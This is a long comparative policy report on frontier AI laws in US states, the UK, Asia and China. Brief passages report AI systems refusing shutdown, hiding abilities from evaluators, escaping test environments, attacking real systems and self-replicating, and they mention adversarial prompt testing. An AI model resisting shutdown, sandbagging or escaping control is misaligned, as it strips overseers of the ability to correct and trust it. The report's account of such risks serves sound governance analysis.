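SB 53 requires transparency reports only for deployed models, meaning those made available to a third party, so a model that a laboratory uses only in-house needs no report. Yet such a model could evade its developer's control, or an employee could misuse it. The Act therefore separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they notify the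 office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also must not misstate how well they comply with their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

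Smaller frontier developers share some of these duties, including the basic transparency report and the ban on false statements. But the civil penalties section applies only to large developers, so the attorney general cannot use it to fine a smaller one that ignores its duties.

### New York's rewrite

The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models that exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology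 industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' desire for stronger safeguards. Hochul spoke of a "unified benchmark" with California.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the agreed amendment became law on 27 March 2026. The text before the New York State Legislature repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with a new one, whose definitions of catastrophic risk, frontier model and safety incident match California's almost word for word. The new article also includes the ten framework topics, the transparency report, the summaries on internal use and the ban on false statements. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

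The California and New York laws still differ in some ways. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A paragraph of general intentions might satisfy California's wording but probably not New York's, though no court has ruled on this yet. New York also gives the developer less freedom over the timing of its internal-use summaries, because the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

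The largest addition is a registration duty. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or ownership of the model passes to someone else. It must also pay a share of the office's costs.

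The filing requirement resembles a licence, since operating without the filing is illegal, but the Act gives the office no power to refuse a complete filing because it considers a model unsafe. The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run. New York's office can consider adding reporting and publication requirements by regulation, such as having developers send it their frameworks, while California would need another statute to add duties of that kind.

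### Illinois

Illinois became the third state to adopt the template when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. That may be because most of the duties were already familiar to them and the same definitions are easier to deal with than new ones.

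The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows New York's disclosure statement, including the ownership lists and fees, but requires annual renewal. The risk summaries in a transparency report must be machine-readable, which should make it easier for outsiders to compare models. The act also includes the independent audit that California dropped.

The duty to file a disclosure statement begins on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework begins only in 2028. This gap makes little practical difference to a developer that already follows SB 53.

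| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework duty January 2028 |
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
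| Ownership filing | None | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed at least every year |
| Fees for running the law | None | Yes | Yes |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |

### Whistleblowers

Most of the information these laws require comes from the company's own management, so an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a published report is wrong.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. A large developer must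 also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief its officers and directors on the reports every quarter, excluding any whom a report accuses.

The rules on proof favour the employee. For example, if the employee shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also stop the retaliation while the case continues and order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

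The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is their narrow coverage. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Under SB 53, an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents may not be covered, even if they are the first to notice a skipped test. That engineer can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

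The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, though some summaries say it does. None of the ten sections of the new article deals with retaliation or employee reports. One section preserves rights under other laws, so an employee in New York must rely on the state's general employment law. Summaries contain other errors too. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for instance, lists audit duties and a July 2027 start date, neither of which is in the amended text.

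Illinois's whistleblower section adopts California's definition of a covered employee and its internal reporting channel, but is somewhat weaker because it lacks California's special rules on proof and legal fees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts stronger internal reporting duties among the Illinois law's distinctive features, though they are distinctive only in comparison with New York.

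### Can a developer write itself an easy framework?

SB 53 can be criticized, like the EU's Code, for letting companies set their own limits. But in California, companies do not have to justify those limits to a regulator, and the statute sets no minimum for any of the ten topics. This gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises twenty tests before each release and skips one can be fined, while one that promises a single easy test and always runs it complies in full.

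SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to contain protections that, if carried out, would amount to reasonable care. In judging whether a developer had taken such care, a court could have considered whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. SB 53 has no equivalent, and the attorney general cannot seek a penalty merely because a developer's framework is worse than its competitors'.

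Defenders of the law reply that publication helps discourage weak frameworks. Researchers, journalists and business customers can compare frameworks, and a company that promises one easy test will look bad beside one that promises twenty. A company that weakens its framework must publicly justify the change. The ban on false statements prohibits a company from advertising a strong framework while keeping a weak one, and whistleblowers make such a lie riskier.

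This reply works well when a developer is dishonest or quietly weakens its commitments. It works much less well when a developer honestly describes a framework that was weak from the start, because nothing in the description is false. Public criticism also depends on readers who can recognise a poor test, and redactions may hide the details they need. New York's requirement for detail helps a little, since specific promises are easier to criticise than vague ones.

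Developers also face pressure from ordinary liability law, because none of the three laws gives them immunity in return for publishing a framework. If a model contributed to a disaster, the victims could still sue, and they could try to use the developer's thin framework, and its competitors' fuller ones, as evidence of carelessness. A rival bill in Illinois, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have weakened that pressure. As introduced, it would have protected a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could then have gained this protection with a protocol that required little of it.

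The objection is therefore largely correct about the minimum that SB 53 guarantees. The law's supporters can answer that weak frameworks, once public, give legislators the evidence they need to write a stricter law. But California has no procedure for turning that evidence into stricter rules. The Department of Technology's annual review, first due by 1 January 2027, is only required to consider which models and developers the law should cover, not what their frameworks should contain.

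## The UK, Japan, Singapore and India: principles and existing regulators

The UK, Japan, Singapore and India issue principles and guidance for AI and mostly leave enforcement to the regulators that already supervise banks, hospitals and other businesses. None of the four has a law that requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework or test a model before release.

### The case for sector regulators

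A sector regulator knows how much harm a mistake can do in its own field. A bank's marketing team can tolerate a model that invents a detail in one summary out of five hundred, but a hospital that uses the same model to write discharge letters cannot. A financial regulator already has complaints data, staff who understand lending and regular contact with the banks. A new AI agency would have to acquire that kind of knowledge for every industry at once.

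Regulators can also revise guidance faster than legislatures can amend statutes. The EU needed eight months and an amending regulation to postpone its high-risk duties. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore, by contrast, issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026.

Broad duties, like California's disclosure rules, go out of date more slowly than detailed ones. A duty to treat customers fairly covers both a chatbot and an agent that moves money between accounts, and it lets the bank adopt better safeguards as they appear. Such duties are also already in force. A British bank that scores loan applicants with AI must treat them fairly now, whereas the EU's AI-specific duties for credit scoring start in December 2027. European banks, however, have also long had to obey banking and discrimination law.

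Relying on principles and existing regulators creates uncertainty. A small company may not know how much explanation counts as "appropriate", and two regulators may give it different answers. Some fields also lack a regulator. In Britain, no authority supervises recruitment the way the Financial Conduct Authority supervises lending, so an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool may have to bring a discrimination claim alone.

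### The UK's five principles

The UK's approach dates from a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in which the Conservative government of the time set out five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably, and organisations should keep checking them for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
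- **Fairness.** AI should not discriminate unlawfully, undermine people's legal rights or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** Someone identifiable should answer for the system.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The government did not put the principles into law. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, and in 2024 asked the main ones to publish plans for doing so. No regulator can fine a company for breaching a principle as such. The financial regulator, for example, acts on unfairness through its consumer rules, and the data protection regulator does so through privacy law. The white paper raised the possibility of a later statutory duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but Parliament has not enacted one. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds,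 still described Britain's system as sector-based, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

Coordination has become less settled. The white paper made central government responsible for monitoring risks that cross sectors, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took on that work. Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded the department in July 2026 (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance now handles the wider work on AI and reports directly to the prime minister. Four regulators with digital responsibilities also meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has no powers of its own.

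The UK also has the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023. Its more than 100 technical specialists test advanced models, often before release, but it is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to new models or any action when its assessment differs from the company's. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied also lacks the power to act on its findings.

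### What became of the frontier AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise more cautiously. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government never introduced a bill.

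In 2026 ministers began seeking narrower powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by September they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He had in mind the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. He wanted to consider how organisations could report near misses and how the bill could address the risk of AI systems escaping human oversight.

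The government tabled an AI amendment to that bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its stated aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the amendment, interprets it much more broadly. On that reading, if an energy company relies on a model, the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based, and ministers could then inspect it, require tests and impose sanctions. The later regulations will largely determine which description is more accurate. Even on Smith's reading, ministers would have these powers only over developers whose models are used by an essential service, not over frontier developers in general.

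A dedicated law then became less likely. At the start of December the government wanted international agreement first, and said it would seek common safeguards through the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December Reynolds rejected a new law outright. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced ones. Shortly before this, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

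Reynolds also said that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). That is true of any single law, but the 2024 promise was only to place duties on a few companies, several of which now have those duties in California and the EU.

### Japan

Japan has an AI statute, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but it works mainly through persuasion. The Act requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's AI policies, but sets no fine for refusing. Prabhakar and colleagues list its instruments as guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. If AI has infringed people's rights, the government can study the case, advise the company and publish its findings.

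Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet under the prime minister, coordinates policy. Ministries supply the detail in voluntary guidelines for businesses, and existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply.

A developer that ignores the guidance therefore risks its reputation and its relations with officials. This can matter a lot to a Japanese company that needs permits, subsidies or public contracts from the same ministries, but a foreign laboratory has less to lose. In October 2025, for example, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe the copyright in Japanese anime and games with its video generator Sora 2. If OpenAI had not complied, the government could only have issued more guidance or publicised the matter under the Promotion Act. A binding order would have required a court ruling under copyright law.

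### Singapore

Singapore has no general AI statute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, coordinates most of the guidance on AI. It published a general AI governance framework in 2019, one for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in 2026. The 2026 framework covers issues such as how much an agent may do without human approval and who is accountable for its actions.

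The authority also offers software that companies can use to test their own systems. AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines technical tests, such as whether a system treats groups of people differently, with a checklist of the company's internal procedures. The company receives a report that it can show to customers, but there is no pass mark. The original tests did not suit generative AI, so a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, runs standard question sets on language models and helps testers attack them with hostile prompts.

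These tools give companies that want to test their products a cheap way to do it, and customers may come to expect the reports. They have much less effect on companies that would rather not know what testing would find. The authority cannot penalise a developer for ignoring the frameworks, though other laws may still apply, including the privacy statute, the central bank's rules for financial firms and a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates. Singapore is thus willing to write binding rules for particular harms, while leaving general safety practice voluntary.

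### India

India briefly took a much stricter approach. In March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. They set out seven principles, or "sutras", including "innovation over restraint", and recommend voluntary safeguards, a national database of AI incidents and targeted amendments where existing law has gaps. They also propose an AI Governance Group drawn from ministries and regulators to coordinate this work, a committee of experts to advise it, and an AI Safety Institute for research and testing. Prabhakar and colleagues describe India's governance structure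 as still evolving.

A developer faces no penalty for ignoring India's guidelines, but it can still be liable under the laws on information technology, privacy and consumer protection, and the central bank can act against a lender that uses AI badly. India has also made some duties binding. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on synthetic content. Those rules apply to the services that create or carry such content and do not address dangerous model capabilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid.

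### One model in a bank and a hospital

Suppose an American laboratory sells the same frontier model to a British bank for summarising loan applications and to an English hospital for summarising patient records. The laboratory then updates the model. The new version summarises most documents better but occasionally adds false facts to summaries of long ones. The bank refuses loans because of debts that do not exist, and a doctor reads about an allergy that the patient does not have.

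| Party | Who can reach it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Financial Conduct Authority; Prudential Regulation Authority | Treatment of customers; financial soundness, resilience and control of suppliers |
| Hospital | Care Quality Commission | Safe care |
| Bank and hospital | Data protection regulator | Accuracy and security of personal data |
| Laboratory | Data protection regulator | Its own handling of personal data |
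| Laboratory, in some cases | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Only if it supplies the model for a medical purpose |
| Laboratory, in some cases | Financial regulators | Only if the Treasury designates it as a critical supplier to finance |

The regulators have strong powers over the two customers, the bank and the hospital. The Financial Conduct Authority can demand the bank's records, stop it from using the model for loans and fine it. A regulated firm remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier, so the bank cannot shift the blame to the laboratory. The Care Quality Commission can inspect the hospital and impose conditions on it. Each customer therefore has good reason to test the model before relying on it and to check its output afterwards.

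Ordinarily, neither regulator can order the laboratory to restore the old version, explain what it changed or warn its other customers. The bank can ask for these things under its contract if it negotiated such terms. The hospital must ask separately. If the bank discovers the fault first, no AI-specific rule requires anyone to tell the hospital.

The exceptions for the laboratory are narrow. The medicines agency regulates software as a medical device according to its intended purpose. It has said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to qualify, but a laboratory that advertises its model as a diagnostic tool takes on a device maker's duties. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if the failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designation lets regulators examine the resilience of the laboratory's services to financial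 firms, but gives them no authority over what else the model can do.

If the update also made the model far better at breaking into hospital networks, the bank and the hospital would have no reason to notice, since neither uses it for that. Criminal law applies to anyone who carries out such an attack, but no British regulator can require the laboratory to test for this ability before release or delay the release if the result is alarming. The AI Security Institute might find the problem if the laboratory had given it the model.

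### Does anyone need to own the model layer?

Critics of the sectoral approach argue that more guidance cannot close this gap, because each regulator's powers stop at the edge of its sector. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. It found, for example, that the state cannot demand access to a model, make developers report serious incidents or halt a deployment. The state also lacks adequate safeguards for models that anyone can download, which the company cannot recall once it has released them. Sectoral supervision also duplicates work. A hundred hospitals may each examine the same model, with less information than its developer could give to one central authority.

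The committee does not want to abolish the sectoral system. It recommends a combination of measures, including targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

The government replies that a country without a frontier developer gains more by cooperating. A laboratory may show unreleased models to skilled government scientists because their findings are useful to it, but may become more guarded if those findings could lead to a fine. Constantin reports that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created. There is evidence that cooperation produces results. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

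The arrangement is fragile. In the same statement, Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access", and the UK would have little recourse if either stopped cooperating. He also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but he had no general legal power to enforce this.

A law might endanger access, but how much is uncertain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But the UK has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%, and about nine in ten releases reached the EU without delay even though it has one. The figures also cover products on sale, not the institute's early access, which officials fear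 losing. A developer could end that access and still sell to British customers.

The risk also depends on what the law requires. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks in California, and those that signed the EU's Code send reports to the AI Office. A British duty to supply the same documents would add little work and give them little reason to leave the market. A power to demand unreleased models or halt a launch would give them a stronger reason to leave, but without that power the UK will continue to depend on their consent.

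## China: state review of AI services before launch

In China, a company must assess the security of a new chatbot and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before offering it to the public. No British regulator can delay a chatbot's launch. The Chinese review mainly concerns the content the service generates. China still relies mostly on non-binding frameworks and company pledges to address the severe risks of frontier models, such as help with weapons or loss of control.

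### The case for security first and small, fast rules

Chinese officials treat security and development as equal aims. In their view, a chatbot that spreads rumours or helps people organise unrest threatens social stability, but falling behind in AI also makes a country less secure. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gives both aims equal weight and names innovation as the first priority. The concern with stability explains why the review comes before launch, since a popular service can show a false claim to millions of people within hours and a fine months later does not undo that.

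Supporters of this model also prefer to address each problem with a short rule and leave a general law for later. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends these "small, fast, nimble" rules in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He argues that AI's uses differ so much that an early general law would contain little more than vague principles, and that court cases and local experiments will give legislators material for a better one. Dai Xin of Peking University adds that regulators could reuse methods they developed for social media, games and online shopping. China's regulators had rules on generative AI in effect by August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force.

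The drawback is a patchwork of ministry rules that rank below statutes. Zhi himself wants a higher-ranking law to govern filing and security assessment. Companies have an interest in this too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that an article in *Science* with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba called for a consolidated law to make the rules clearer and more consistent.

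A more basic objection is that "stability" covers political criticism as well as dangerous rumours. The same review discourages companies from releasing chatbots that invent bank failures and chatbots that discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A democracy could therefore adopt the review procedure but would need different criteria.

### Three sets of rules in eighteen months

The first rules, in force since March 2022, cover recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a video feed or a shopping app. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Companies must also file basic facts about their algorithms with the regulator if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means that people can use them to express opinions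 or organise. The later AI rules use the same test.

The second set of rules, in force since January 2023, covers synthetic media such as face swaps and cloned voices, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis". Providers must verify their users' identities and label output that could mislead the public. They must also tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit.

The third set is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and be reasonably transparent and reliable. Training data must come from lawful sources. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Article 17 also requires the security assessment and filing for services that meet the public-opinion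 test.

### How a service gets its filing number

A Chinese laboratory that wants to open its own chatbot to the public first checks its training data and model against GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard written by TC260. The standard lists 31 risks, which Zhang and colleagues group under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

Under TC260's earlier version of these requirements, from February 2024, evaluators had to put at least 1,000 questions to the model and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it was not supposed to answer, and could refuse no more than 5% of a third set, which it was. The third set included questions on China's political system and history, so a developer could not pass by making the model avoid every sensitive subject.

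The laboratory sends its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them and passes the case to the national office. If the filing succeeds, the service receives a number and appears on a public list. The procedure is called *beian*, which ordinarily means notifying an authority, but the laboratory has to wait for the result before launching the service. A laboratory releasing a model in the EU does not have to wait in this way.

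A company that builds an app on an already filed model follows a shorter process and registers with a local office. Apps already on the market must show users which model they use and that model's number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of these, 133 services and 224 apps or functions did so in September and October alone. The system can therefore process many services, but the totals include only successful applications, so they are little help in judging how strict it is.

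### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content, and a mandatory national standard sets out their format. Visible or audible labels mark text, images, recordings and videos as AI-generated. A hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the service that produced it.

Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, add a notice for viewers. If the label is missing but the uploader says the content is AI-generated, or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must mark it as possible or suspected AI content. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user may ask a provider for output without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. The EU's duty to add machine-readable marks began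 almost a year after China's, and the AI Act does not give platforms a comparable duty to check uploads.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, put AI into a national statute. Its new article commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. It does not require developers to test for any particular danger. It matters for frontier AI mainly because it gives regulators a firmer legal basis for imposing such a duty later.

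### Why the trigger is a public service

Training compute, the test the EU and the US states largely rely on, would be a poor test for China's main concern, public opinion, because a small model can write a forbidden slogan or a false rumour as easily as a large one. A service's effect on public opinion depends on whether the public can use it.

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The table is based on the assumption that every public service meets the public-opinion test.

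| Activity | Procedure under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| A laboratory opens its own chatbot to the public | Filing with the national regulator |
| A software company builds a public app on a filed model | Registration with a local office |
| A bank uses a model only for its own staff | None |
| A laboratory trains a very large model and keeps it in-house | None |
| A laboratory only publishes a model's weights | Generally none, but anyone who uses them for a public service in China must file or register |

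The last two rows matter most for severe risks. A laboratory's most capable model may be one it has not released, and the filing rules have no equivalent of the summaries on internal use that California requires. Open weights, the downloadable files that let anyone run a model, create another gap. Many leading Chinese models are released this way. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot update every copy. Data protection, cybersecurity and criminal law still apply in all these cases, but none requires a test for dangerous capabilities before training or publication.

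In early 2026, the authorities responded quickly to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run themselves, but only after Chinese companies and local governments had widely adopted it. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data.

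### Severe risks in frameworks, standards and pledges

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. It has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, one a year since 2024, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not binding, but it shows which dangers officials take seriously and guides later standards. The 2025 version warned that people could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and added preventing loss of control as a principle.

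Version 3.0, from September 2026, goes further and describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed human foresight and control. TC260 wants AI to remain under human control at all times and calls for internationally agreed norms on catastrophic risk. Unlike the filing rules, the framework grades risks partly by how capable a system is, along with where and how widely people use it. An appendix covers the management of AI agents.

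The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, used even stronger language in November. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

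Little of this has reached the standards that companies apply. Under the February 2024 requirements, providers were to watch for long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. But Zhang and colleagues find that the current requirements deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and they recommend a new standard for catastrophic risks. TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025, which are also advisory, sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

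A newer industry standard on AI risk management, YD/T 7173-2026, took effect on 1 November 2026. It sorts risks into four grades and calls for independent audits of models. *推动AI强化安全治理能力* (Song Jie, 2026) gives minor financial damage as an example of the lowest grade and the shutdown of a critical business as an example of the highest. Both examples concern losses to organisations, not whether a model could help someone with a pathogen.

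In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework with two kinds of threshold. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more safeguards and oversight. "Red lines" mark unacceptable risks, such as making harmful biological agents much easier to obtain, and crossing one can lead to limits on development or release.

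Chinese companies have published little about their safety practices. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not released the findings. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the promised safety framework by December 2025, nor had five of the seventeen other signatories. This lack of disclosure matters more as Chinese models improve. According to independent assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues, the leading Chinese models were only three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models by mid-2026.

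### Proposals for frontier emergencies

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, British and American institutions, build on the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They want the regulator to make filing conditional on two further steps:

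- The developer would write a safety framework, as in California, with capability thresholds above the model's present level and safeguards for each.
- The model would go through tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, alongside the existing 31.

For the later phases, they suggest that developers be ready to suspend a dangerous model, that operators of computing clusters watch for AI systems copying themselves, and that companies and agencies rehearse emergencies together. RAND, an American research organisation, has also proposed procedures for detecting and containing a model that escapes control.

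Using the filing system is attractive because the regulator already runs it and can refuse a service. But the new tests would have the same limits as the system. A laboratory that never offered its model to the public would not have to do the tests, and one that did might do them only after training had finished. Zhang and colleagues also accept that such tests can miss unforeseen dangers and that companies may under-report their results.

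In *AI越界警示*, Hu Naying (2026) proposes managing risk earlier, from the research stage onwards. Hu works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute whose own tests found that some frontier models attacked real systems under certain conditions. She recommends stricter treatment for more capable and dangerous models, incident reporting, and independent tests before the release of highly autonomous ones. Developers would repeat the assessment after a major update or when they gave a model new tools or permissions. Her proposal would cover some of the in-house work that filing misses. Hu concedes that China's methods for evaluating models during research and testing still need work, and her article does not name an authority that would enforce the duties.

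### No general AI law yet

China had no national law devoted to AI in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said on 3 November that the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. The State Council had made a similar promise in its 2026 legislative plan in May. The national legislature was more cautious in its own plan, telling the bodies concerned to research and draft a law, to be deliberated "as circumstances permit". The State Council had already included an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024.

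Cities and provinces are writing their own AI rules. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Liaowang, describes them as exploring the way for national regulation. Scholars have also drafted model laws. The version from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to assess a model's risks before and during deployment and to run a safety management system.

A general AI law would not necessarily impose duties on frontier developers. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are access to data and computing power, a stronger legal basis for filing and assessment, clearer liability, and China's role in global governance. He does not list tests for catastrophic capabilities.

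## The US federal government: voluntary testing and the override of state law

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The Trump administration tests new models by agreement with their developers, and since 2025 it has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. Members of Congress mostly disagree about how many state laws a federal law should displace (known as preemption) and what it should require instead.

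### The case for one light national rule

A developer cannot easily train a separate version of a frontier model for each state. If fifty states wrote their own rules, a developer would have to meet the strictest rule on each point, and the strictest state would in effect make policy for people who cannot vote there. The Attorney General's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, January 2026) quotes President Trump's warning about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he says is hardest on start-ups. A large company can afford lawyers to reconcile fifty sets of definitions and deadlines, but a small one may not be able to.

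Frontier risk is also a matter of national security. A model that can break into a power grid's computers endangers the whole country, and the agencies that know most about such attacks, such as the National Security Agency, are federal. They can test a model against classified information that state officials are not allowed to see. The federal government must also weigh a model's dangers against the danger of falling behind China, a decision for which state legislatures lack the intelligence reports and are not responsible.

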